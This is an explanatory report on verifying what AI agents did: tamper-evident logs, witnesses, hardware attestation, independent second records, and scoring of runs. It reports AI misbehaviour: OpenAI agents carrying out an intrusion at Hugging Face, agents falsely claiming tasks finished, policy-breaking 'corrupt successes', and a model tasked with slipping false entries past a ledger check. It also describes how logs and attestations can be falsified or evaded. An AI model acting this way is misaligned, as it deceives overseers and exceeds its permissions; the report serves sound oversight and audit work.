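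The researchers' fork test doesn't cover this case. They recorded a second branch with a separate recorder and compared it with the checkpoints already published for the first. The verifier therefore knew which checkpoints were genuine, so any difference in content was almost certain to show. Before October begins, the manufacturer should give the bank or the auditor a document that names its address. If one address then publishes two checkpoints for the same batch, the researchers treat the earlier as valid and the later as evidence of misbehaviour.

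The table adapts their comparison of who must be trusted. It adds a last column on split views and includes the firm's address in their entry for blockchains.

| Scheme | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Settled beforehand | Would it reveal a second version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log held by the firm | The firm | Nothing | No |
| Checkpoints signed by the firm | Whoever holds the signing key | The firm's public key | Only if recipients compare them |
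| RFC 3161 timestamps | The timestamping service | Which service to use | No, the service would sign both |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough witnesses | Which log to use | Yes, if someone looks up all the firm's entries |
| Public blockchain | The continued running of the chain | The firm's contract and address | Yes, for that address |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They think a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when two parties have already agreed on an auditor. The manufacturer is in this position, since its bank or auditor could store the checkpoints. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies' agents have dealt with each other and neither company trusts the other's choice of witness.

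None of these schemes preserves the log itself, so the firm also needs a backup.

### How often to publish a checkpoint

Someone who takes over the logging machine can still rewrite the entries since the last outside checkpoint. The exposure window is the time that those entries cover:

exposure window = events per checkpoint × average time between events

Shorter windows require more checkpoints, and each one costs money to publish on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues published 100 checkpoints on a test network, using an average of 91,800 gas each. Gas measures the computing work that Ethereum charges for. They projected the cost of recording 100,000 events, assuming one event per second and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency. The table compares Ethereum with a layer-2 network, a cheaper chain built on top of it.

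| Events per checkpoint | Exposure window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The gas use was measured, but the dollar figures depend on fees and exchange rates that change constantly. The layer-2 figures are based on an assumed fee of 1/3,000 of Ethereum's.

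With a checkpoint every 100 entries, the window for the manufacturer's agent would be half an hour of work, plus any idle time between invoices. A checkpoint at the end of each run would reduce it to six minutes. Those 400 checkpoints a month would cost about $0.92 on the layer-2 network, compared with about $2,750 on Ethereum. Even a checkpoint for each of the month's 8,000 entries would cost about $18 on the layer-2 network, so cost isn't a good reason for this firm to accept a long window.

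The timing of checkpoints can matter more than their number. The harness could publish a checkpoint after step 4 of the invoice run, when the finance manager has approved the payment, and wait for confirmation before submitting the payment in step 5. The firm then couldn't add the approval to the log after paying.

In the Flight Recorder's design, an agent that loses its network connection carries on without checkpoints until the connection returns. A dishonest firm could also delay a checkpoint while it decided what the log should contain, so someone outside the firm has to notice when a checkpoint is late.

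### A small working witness

The open-source Python package halo-record shows how little a witness needs. Its author, Brian Kuan, designed it for companies that sell agents and must answer customers' questions about what those agents did. The package records each tool call, model call or approval in a hash chain, storing hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw inputs.

The command `halo anchor` sends the witness the number of records and the latest hash, and `halo anchor --check` compares the current log with those stored values. Suppose the witness has a count of 8,000 for October, and the firm then deletes the 20 records of the run with the €6,100 payment and rebuilds the chain. The new log has only 7,980 records. If the firm adds 20 harmless records to restore the count, the latest hash still differs from the witness's copy.

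The documentation overstates this check by calling it a test of completeness. The witness can reveal that someone removed a record that a checkpoint already covered, but the check will still pass if the harness never recorded a payment.

A firm can run its own witness, but this would give an outsider no extra reason to believe the log. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, which would be better but would depend on fees from the companies whose logs it checks. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, he said that vendors volunteer "because it closes deals", and that most people using the package so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

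Kuan also pointed to an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. He said Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Investigators could have used an outside count to find how many records were missing from any log it covered, but not to restore them.

### Attesting the software that wrote the log

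Witnesses store whatever checkpoints the harness sends, so the firm could modify its harness to leave out payments it wants to hide. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software was running. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer whose memory the processor shields from other software, including software an administrator controls.

The IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2023) describes the general approach, which starts from a root of trust. This is a component, often in hardware, that helps establish whether other components are trustworthy by collecting or signing measurements of them. For the manufacturer's harness, the process could work like this:

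1. The processor hashes the software that it loads into the TEE. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The harness creates a signing key inside the TEE. It then requests a report that contains the measurement, a hash of its public key and a random number from the verifier.
3. The processor signs the report with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the one expected for a published version of the harness.
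5. The auditor can then treat log entries signed with the harness's key as the output of that version.

The random number prevents the firm from reusing an old report. The comparison in step 4 is useful only if someone has inspected the published version and confirmed that its source code produces the expected measurement. Otherwise the auditor knows that a particular program was running, but not what it does.

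If the signing key stays inside the TEE, the firm can't rewrite October's entries and sign them itself, as it could with ordinary signatures. It could still stop the harness, restore an old copy of the log and let the agent continue from there, creating a second history with valid signatures. The firm therefore needs a witness even with attested hardware.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, putting the gateway that carries out tool calls inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Without attestation, an auditor has to trust that the firm sent every action through the recorder. Attestation would let the auditor check that the gateway was an unmodified, published build. It would also make the recorder harder to bypass, but only if the gateway were the agent's sole route to its tools. The manufacturer could arrange this by storing the agent's portal password only in the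 TEE.

### The TRACE specification

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a proposed common format for this kind of evidence. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and released a preview in June 2026. OPAQUE then contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation (2026), which announced on 25 August that it would provide vendor-neutral governance.

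A TRACE record contains an attestation and details of the model, the rules in force and the tools the agent called, all covered by one signature. The format reuses existing standards, including SCITT for public registration. The preview supports Intel and AMD processors with the relevant protections, and Nvidia's H100 chips.

The documentation for *TRACE v0.1* includes an example record for a payment-processing agent. The last column of the table shows what else an auditor would need if the record concerned invoice 4471.

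| Part of the record | Content in the example | What the auditor would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Evidence from the provider, if the model runs on its servers |
| Runtime | Processor type and measurement | The published software that produces this measurement |
| Policy | Version and hash of the rules, and the setting "enforce" | The rules themselves |
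| Tool transcript | One hash and a count of three calls | The transcript, with the payee and the amount |
| Appraisal | A verifier's positive result | A reason to trust the verifier, or a way to repeat its checks |
| Transparency | A link to a public registry | Confirmation that the firm registered no conflicting record |

The model entry in the example names a Claude model, which customers normally use through servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company. A processor running the manufacturer's harness can't measure weights on somebody else's server, so the hash would be only a statement by the provider unless the provider supplied its own attestation.

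Mboizi (2026) writes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that TRACE evidence can verify that a workload ran under the recorded conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. TRACE also doesn't record the model's chain of thought. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore went too far in the second half of his statement to Infosecurity Magazine that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did".

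The specification is still at version 0.1, and its developers warn of breaking changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE package in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is weak evidence of how many organisations use it. TRACE's governance plans also changed. The Linux Foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

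### The Right to History system

Most people who run agents on their own computers have no cloud provider to keep a log for them. Zhang argues that they are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what those agents do, and calls this the Right to History. Zhang's prototype, PunkGo, is an ordinary program, although the paper calls it a kernel. It doesn't use a TEE, and Zhang lists adding one as future work.

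PunkGo is the only component allowed to write to the log. When an agent submits an action, PunkGo first checks whether the agent has permission for that action and target. It then reserves part of the agent's budget, checks the format of the request, deducts from the budget, adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The budget, which Zhang calls energy, limits how much each agent can do.

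The owner can also require human approval for certain actions. If the manufacturer set such a rule for payments over €5,000, PunkGo would log a request at step 4, wait for the finance manager's answer, and log that answer as a separate entry. If she refused, the agent would lose 20% of the reserved budget, which discourages agents from flooding people with requests.

Zhang measured the prototype on a desktop computer:

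| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to record a read-only action | 0.67 ms |
| Median time to record other actions | About 1.3 ms |
| Mixed actions recorded per second | 412 |
| Software time for an approval, excluding the person's decision | About 3 ms |
| Time to produce an inclusion proof, 1,000 entries | 1.4 ms |
| Time to produce an inclusion proof, 10,000 entries | 19 ms |

These speeds are more than enough for the manufacturer's agent. Proofs take longer as the log grows because the software loads every stored hash, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries for this reason. The manufacturer's log would reach that size in just over a year. If proof time kept growing in proportion to the log, a proof would then take about 0.2 seconds, which an auditor would hardly notice.

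The security tests were small. In one, Zhang recorded five actions and changed the third directly in the database, and the inclusion proof for that action then failed. This shows that the software detects an edit when the tree is left unchanged, but not that it would detect one if the attacker also rebuilt the tree.

In another test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions. PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted actions and rejected the other five without logging them. An auditor would want to know about those five, since repeated attempts to reach a forbidden account could be the first sign that an attacker has hijacked the agent. Zhang argues that the budget limits such probing, but according to the paper's description, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before it reserves any budget, so the attempt uses none of it. Zhang suggests logging rejections as an optional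 extension, but a firm using a payment agent should treat it as essential.

PunkGo also doesn't carry out actions itself. The agent runs a command and then submits the result with hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format but not whether the result is real. Zhang acknowledges this and compares PunkGo to a certificate log, which records what an authority claims to have issued. Running PunkGo in a TEE would protect the program and its record of the agent's claims, but an agent could still invent a result or run a command without reporting it.

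### What attestation leaves open

An attestation covers only what happens inside the attested boundary. If the manufacturer's agent has a second portal login, or a colleague runs a copy of the agent on an ordinary laptop, payments can leave the account without passing through the attested harness. The attestation will remain valid because nothing inside the TEE has changed.

An attestation report also proves the machine's state only at the moment the processor generated it, as the essay *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* points out. A harness might start in its approved form and then load an add-on that the original measurement doesn't cover. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, attestation at launch is well established, but continuous attestation of running software remains largely undefined. The framework proposes a way to fill this gap, and a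 working group has released it for public review.

Hardware flaws are a more basic problem. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from effects such as timing or memory traffic, and each type of TEE is vulnerable in different ways. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to observe a server's memory traffic and extract attestation keys. An operator with such a key could produce a valid attestation for software that never ran in a TEE.

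The attack requires physical access to the server. An operator that runs its own machines always has this access, while an outside hacker rarely does. An auditor should therefore give less weight to an attestation from a server in the manufacturer's office than to one from a cloud provider's data centre, though the auditor then has to trust the provider not to help the manufacturer carry out the attack. The attestation report doesn't show where the server was, so the auditor would need to confirm the location with the provider.

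Even flawless hardware would record false input. Suppose a fraudster takes over the toolmaker's email account and sends invoice 4471 with a different bank account number. The finance manager approves the payment, the portal accepts it, and an attested harness records every step correctly and sends its checkpoints on time. The auditor would find a sound log of a payment to the wrong person, and would learn of the fraud only by asking the toolmaker whether the €8,400 had arrived.

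## Checking the log against a second, independent record

Hash chains, outside witnesses and attested hardware protect only what the harness has logged. If the harness never logged a payment, an auditor can find it only in somebody else's records. Zhao compares two possible histories to prove that no seal can make up for a missing entry.

### Two histories, one log

Suppose the manufacturer's October log contains two payments over €5,000, each with a valid approval. The log would be identical, including every hash, whether the agent made only those two payments or also made a third, unapproved one that the harness left out.

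An auditor who reads only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the third payment happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Zhao states that any sound decision rule, meaning one that never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one, must return "undecidable" when two histories leave the same records and the claim holds in only one of them.

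The proof uses a simplified model with four assumptions:

- The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can omit an action but never records one it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
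- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

The assumption about accounts may fail, since someone could steal the finance manager's password. The assumption that the audited party invents no actions is reasonable for violations, because a firm has little reason to make up an unapproved payment. It is less safe for good conduct, since a firm might record a check that the agent never ran.

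The coverage result is that the auditor can never return "supported" if the agent could have made an unapproved payment that left no trace in the independent records and that the harness omitted. This holds even if the agent behaved perfectly. Adding such a payment to any history in which the claim is true makes the claim false but leaves the auditor's records unchanged, so the auditor can't tell the two histories apart.

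The result about authorisation applies when a policy requires a person to approve the details of each action, such as the payee and the amount. The independent records might not show this approval for a payment, either because only the harness recorded it or because the portal's entry omits the amount. The same records could then exist even if nobody had approved the payment, so the auditor again can't return "supported". The finance manager's chat reply is not enough because only the harness recorded it.

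The log's seals cannot show that the log is complete. If the firm never logs a payment, the signatures on the other entries remain valid, the chain is unbroken, and the checkpoints at the bank still match. These checks cannot justify a finding of "supported" as long as a violation could be missing from every independent record.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. In the case of the unapproved €6,100 payment, if the approval register is complete, the claim is false in every history that fits the records.

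Zhao's results give necessary but not sufficient conditions. An auditor also needs a reason to believe that no action could bypass the independent writer. The bank's portal records every payment made through it, but not payments the agent makes with a company card on a supplier's website. The manufacturer's claim is easier to support because it covers only payments through the portal.

### The email case

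Zhao illustrates these ideas with invented records from a firm whose agent reads, summarises and emails the documents in one folder. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this claim to external emails with attachments that the agent sent in March 2026, and tests those emails against version 3 of policy P-7.

P-7 requires each of these emails to be covered by a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

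The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway, which computes the hash of each attachment itself. The table shows what an auditor could conclude in five situations.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which allow email to any domain and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
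| B | For one email, the server logged an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway a delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash | This email met the policy; the other March emails remain to be checked |
| C | For an email to a press address, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery; the server's complete log has no matching grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
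| D | For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | This email is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails; the gateway shows four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it |

State C, like the €6,100 payment, depends on the difference between a click and an approval. AIMS, a draft identity standard that Zhao cites, states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

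In state E, the agent may have sent the email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account, so state E alone doesn't show that the agent hid an email. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which client program sent each email. The firm could also have the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything, which would have stopped the email in state C instead of only exposing it.

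The case has two weaknesses that matter to a customer of the firm. The firm owns all three systems, and the gateway counts as independent in Zhao's model only because another team runs it. That is reasonable for an internal audit, but an outsider who suspects the whole firm needs a record written by someone the firm doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's bank. The narrowed claim also leaves out emails without attachments, so it would still hold if an agent pasted a confidential document into the body of a message.

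### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a second, independent record. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only audit log, but the framework itself wrote that log. The other thirteen had no such log.

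An AI model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none that passed. People checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so its findings don't cover what the makers of those products record.

The researchers also tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that falsifies its log as it writes it. They added a chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and modified aider to leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs. In another 14, the modified aider added a paragraph the model never wrote, which reported that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

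Logs can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, or uses an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, 37 of which were missing from the logs. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor may still want to know what the model tried to do.

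Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The proportion is small, but a reader can't tell from a log alone whether it is misleading.

### How well readers spot a false log

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could notice from a log that something was wrong, using logs from fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. For each run, a reader received the harness's log, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final changes to the code.

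The researchers then altered 115 logs in one place each by removing a message, adding one, or changing one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one). They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered log when shown both versions side by side, so the results apply to careful changes.

| Reader | Identified the fault in the code | Called an altered log altered | Called an unaltered log altered |
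|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 79% (11 of 14 tasks) | 37% | 10% |

The logs were useful for finding the fault, since the models identified it in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. Alterations were much harder to spot. Gemini flagged 85% of the altered logs, but it also flagged two in five unaltered ones.

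Every model also overstated how much of its evidence was independent of the agent. Each model had to cite passages for its answers and label whether each passage rested on more than the agent's own words. Gemini labeled 96% of its citations this way, but a mechanical check found that 41% qualified. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 87% and 69% for Claude. Even the check's figures are generous, because it accepted tool output that the harness had saved. At most 22% of any model's citations came from material that the harness had not written.

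Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 aider logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models did better with the invented test report because the log contained no output from any such test. Claude caught it every time and DeepSeek caught it 11 times out of 14. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented report as the agent's own words in all 14 cases.

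Newer models may catch more of these changes, but by Zhao's argument, no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace in the log.

### A ledger at two boundaries

A harness has to call a model, and it has to act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues put a second writer at both of these boundaries:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model saves every request and every reply.
2. A monitor records every process that starts, its exit code (the number a program returns to report success or failure) and every file that changes.
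3. Another program copies the harness's log as the harness writes it, so that later edits show up.
4. All of this goes into an append-only, hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the latest entry.

After the run, software divides the log and the ledger into units, each of which is one message from the model, one tool call's arguments or one tool output. The software then compares the two records. A unit that is only in the ledger is an omission, and a unit that is only in the log is an invention or a rewrite.

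Suppose the finance manager replies "will look at this later", and the harness passes this to the model but logs "approved" instead. Comparing the log with the ledger would show that her reply is missing from the log and that "approved" has no source in the ledger.

Some differences have harmless causes. For example, a harness may log the output of its last tool call without sending it to the model. The researchers therefore wrote a short list of exemptions for each log format, based only on where a unit appears, not on what it contains.

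### Results of the comparison

Dai and colleagues tested the method under increasingly realistic conditions. An auditor usually has a single log and no clean original to compare it with, so the last three rows of the table are the most informative.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that aider falsified during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs used to write the rules, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
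| New runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 109 were 38 of the 43 inventions, all 28 rewrites and 43 of the 44 omissions. The single false alarm in that test understates the false-alarm rate, because the researchers extended the exemptions after reading some of those logs. With only the exemptions named in advance, the software flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs.

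The GPT-5.5 test on three harnesses is the strongest evidence because the researchers committed the rules and exemptions to their repository before the first run. The software found all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The last column counts only false reports of invented or changed content. The software also flagged missing content in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, and in each case SWE-agent had actually dropped a tool call.

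A check could avoid false alarms by accepting almost anything. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different task, and the software flagged every one.

For one of the two additional harnesses, the researchers' original scoring script could not properly read the database export and found only three of the eight omissions. They corrected the script afterwards and found all eight, which the table includes.

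The researchers also gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 logs without being caught. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same run and passed the original check, which tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A payment log that could list one real approval twice would be vulnerable to the same trick. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers added a rule that each ledger entry can account for only one log entry, with an exception for repeated tool output. The new version caught all of the remaining 50, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

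### What the ledger misses

A harness could deceive the model as well as the auditor. Dai and colleagues built one that changed the output of a failing test to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The record of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the log. However, the process monitor had saved the test program's exit code, which showed a failure. Checking the exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failure, and it raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

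Exit codes can show that a test failed, but not what its output contained. In the three-harness GPT-5.5 test, the software missed only one rewrite, which changed the contents of an output from "failed" to "passed". This was the last tool output of the run, and the harness never sent it back to the model. Two of the inventions the software missed in the DeepSeek test were in parts of the log that the rules don't cover, such as the user's prompt.

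The method also assumes the harness can't bypass the proxy or write false entries to the ledger. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by blocking every other route from the harness to the network and giving the two writers separate database accounts. They assumed the operator was honest, and an operator with full control of the database could rewrite the ledger.

A log can be checked against the model provider's own copies of the model calls. In the three-harness test, OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses tested later, OpenAI returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those matched too, but the other 158 calls had no outside record to check against.

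The overhead is modest. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much because it saved repeated versions of the same files. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

All of these runs were coding tasks that took at most seven minutes. The manufacturer's agent works in a browser, which might run all day and return a single exit code in the evening. A process monitor would show that the browser was open, but not that the agent had paid €8,400. The bank's record is the useful one for checking this agent's dealings with the outside world.

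### Choosing a second writer

A firm should choose its second writer according to the claim it wants to support. The table compares the main options.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment portal or gateway | Each payment, with its payee, amount and login | Payments by another route, and the agent's reasons |
| Mail gateway | Each delivery, with its recipient and attachment hashes | Messages through chat services or web forms |
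| Authorisation server | Who approved what, and when | Whether the agent then acted, and what the approver understood |
| Process monitor | Programs, files and exit codes | The effect of a click on a remote website |
| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | What the tools did, and calls to other providers |

For the payment claim, the portal's payment list and approval register already serve as the second, independent record. The auditor needs both, the list to show that money left and the register to show that the payment was approved. Because the agent has a separate login, the auditor also avoids the problem of the fourth email in state E.

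Where no bank portal exists, the firm could have an authorisation server issue a grant for each sensitive action and bind it to the exact details. Zhao warns that having a person confirm every action separately may encourage people to approve without thinking, so the finance manager could approve ten invoices together, as long as the grant lists each payee and amount.

Process monitors suit agents that write and run code. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), an application-level log can miss the actions of agent-generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes (programs started by other programs). A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can still record their processes and files. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, to observe an agent's encrypted network traffic and its requests to the operating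 system. An auditor could then compare the actions specified in the model's output with those the computer performed.

A kernel monitor is independent of the harness but not of the firm, whose administrators can switch it off. It can help the firm find faults in its own harness, but an auditor who suspects the firm itself would also want someone outside the firm to verify the monitor's records.

The model provider is harder for the firm to influence. Its copies could show that the model's output included a request to pay €8,400, or that its input included a warning from the portal. But they can't show whether the payment went through, and the provider may delete them long before an audit. The firm should find out how long the provider keeps them and whether an auditor can obtain them.

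A second record also creates another store of sensitive data. Zhao suggests keeping only the fields the decision rule needs and limiting access and retention. For the payment claim, the approval register needs the approver, payee, invoice number, amount and time, but not the full text of every email the agent read.

### The records available to METR and Redwood

Checking a log against an independent record is hard when one company controls nearly all the records, as an investigation in the summer of 2026 shows. A large group of OpenAI's agents carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on a hacking benchmark. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra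 and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their evidence and its limits in unusual detail.

OpenAI selected the transcripts, supplying about 80 at first and then about 200 more that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the final visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it used a simple search for any agent that had been on the message board the agents used to communicate. The investigators had proposed a similar search.

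They then tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 random messages from a copy of the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely agent behind another six. From this they estimated that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself. Some transcripts ended early, and others had lost material when the system reset an agent's working environment.

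This resembles an auditor's test for unpaid bills, which starts from one record and looks for matching entries in another. The test was sensible, but OpenAI had supplied both records. The investigators could request data but could not themselves retrieve it from OpenAI's systems. The copy of the board also left out messages the agents had exchanged elsewhere, though the investigators believe these were a small minority.

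The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times in between by assuming the agent's messages were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:20, with three messages in between, the method would place those messages at 10:05, 10:10 and 10:15.

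In a test of the method, about 139,000 known times were hidden and each was estimated from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. An auditor could use such estimates to describe the course of an attack over several days, but they would be much too uncertain to settle whether an approval came three seconds before a payment.

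On some points the investigators had to accept OpenAI's word. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also attested that it had erased an earlier message board before the main tests began. The investigators found that some tool calls in the transcripts did not match what had run, so even an unredacted transcript was not always an accurate record.

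The investigators also depended on AI to read the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Their experience fits the Hearsay result that models overrate the evidence in a log.

The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that wanting to keep companies willing to invite outsiders influenced their judgement during editing, although they stand by their conclusions. The Indian Express reported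 that the investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days in total.

OpenAI both operated these agents and provided their models, so its stored copies of the model calls could not serve as an independent record the way they did for Dai and colleagues. Hugging Face's servers were an obvious source for a second record because OpenAI did not control them, but both of the investigation's main data sources came from OpenAI.

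Later assessments have similar restrictions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold some information from Apollo and choose which staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's source for these restrictions is Apollo's own announcement.

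*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends labeling a record "verified" only if the label names who checked it, where the evidence came from, how independent the checker was of the actor, and when the checking stopped. If full independence is impossible, the label should also state the assumptions the checker and the actor share. A label on the July transcripts would have to state that OpenAI ran the agents, selected the transcripts and supplied the message board used to check them.

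## Scoring a run on several dimensions

Once an auditor knows what an agent did, someone still has to judge how well the agent did it. The simplest verdict is pass or fail. The run for invoice 4471 would pass because the toolmaker received its €8,400, but it would also pass if the agent had bypassed the portal's limit and nobody had approved the payment.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run in which the agent reaches the right result but commits a violation on the way. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 76% of a Mistral model's successes on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. The definition also covers runs in which the agent strayed from the user's intent or left a question unanswered, so not all of these runs broke a policy.

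Corrupt successes can be worse than ordinary failures. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a paper on software that blocks forbidden tool calls, points out that a call that breaks a policy and succeeds gives the agent no signal that it should correct itself. The transcript may also look like a success, so a reviewer has little reason to read it closely.

### Seven dimensions and the records they need

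The seven dimensions below cover most of what recent scoring systems measure. The field names are those of the Agent Flight Recorder.

| Dimension | Question | Fields and frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Did the requested result come about? | The request, the effects of the last steps, the final frame, and an outside record such as the bank's payment list |
| Correctness of process | Did the agent take suitable actions, using the right data? | Intent, execution and context provenance for every step, and the frame before each action |
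| Efficiency | How much more work did the agent do than the task needed? | The number of steps, their times, and every retry |
| Side effects | What else did the agent change? | Execution and effects for every step, and the state of files and accounts before and after the run |
| Respect for authorisation | Did the right person or rule permit each action? | Policy evaluation, human approval and event times, and the approval register |
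| Recovery from error | What did the agent do after something went wrong? | The error message, the frame after it, and the arguments of each retry |
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same on other runs of the task? | The logs of all runs, including failed ones, with the model version, prompt and starting state |

A judge should score task completion from the final state, not from the agent's closing message. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming it had finished.

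Side effects are changes that nobody requested, such as an edited supplier record. A payment that the firm wanted but nobody approved has no side effect in this sense, so authorisation needs a separate score. The log alone can't show that nothing else changed. To solve this in their benchmark, Jin and colleagues give each task protected objects that the agent must leave alone, then use a script to compare the final state with the intended one. The manufacturer could compare its supplier records before and after a run in the same way.

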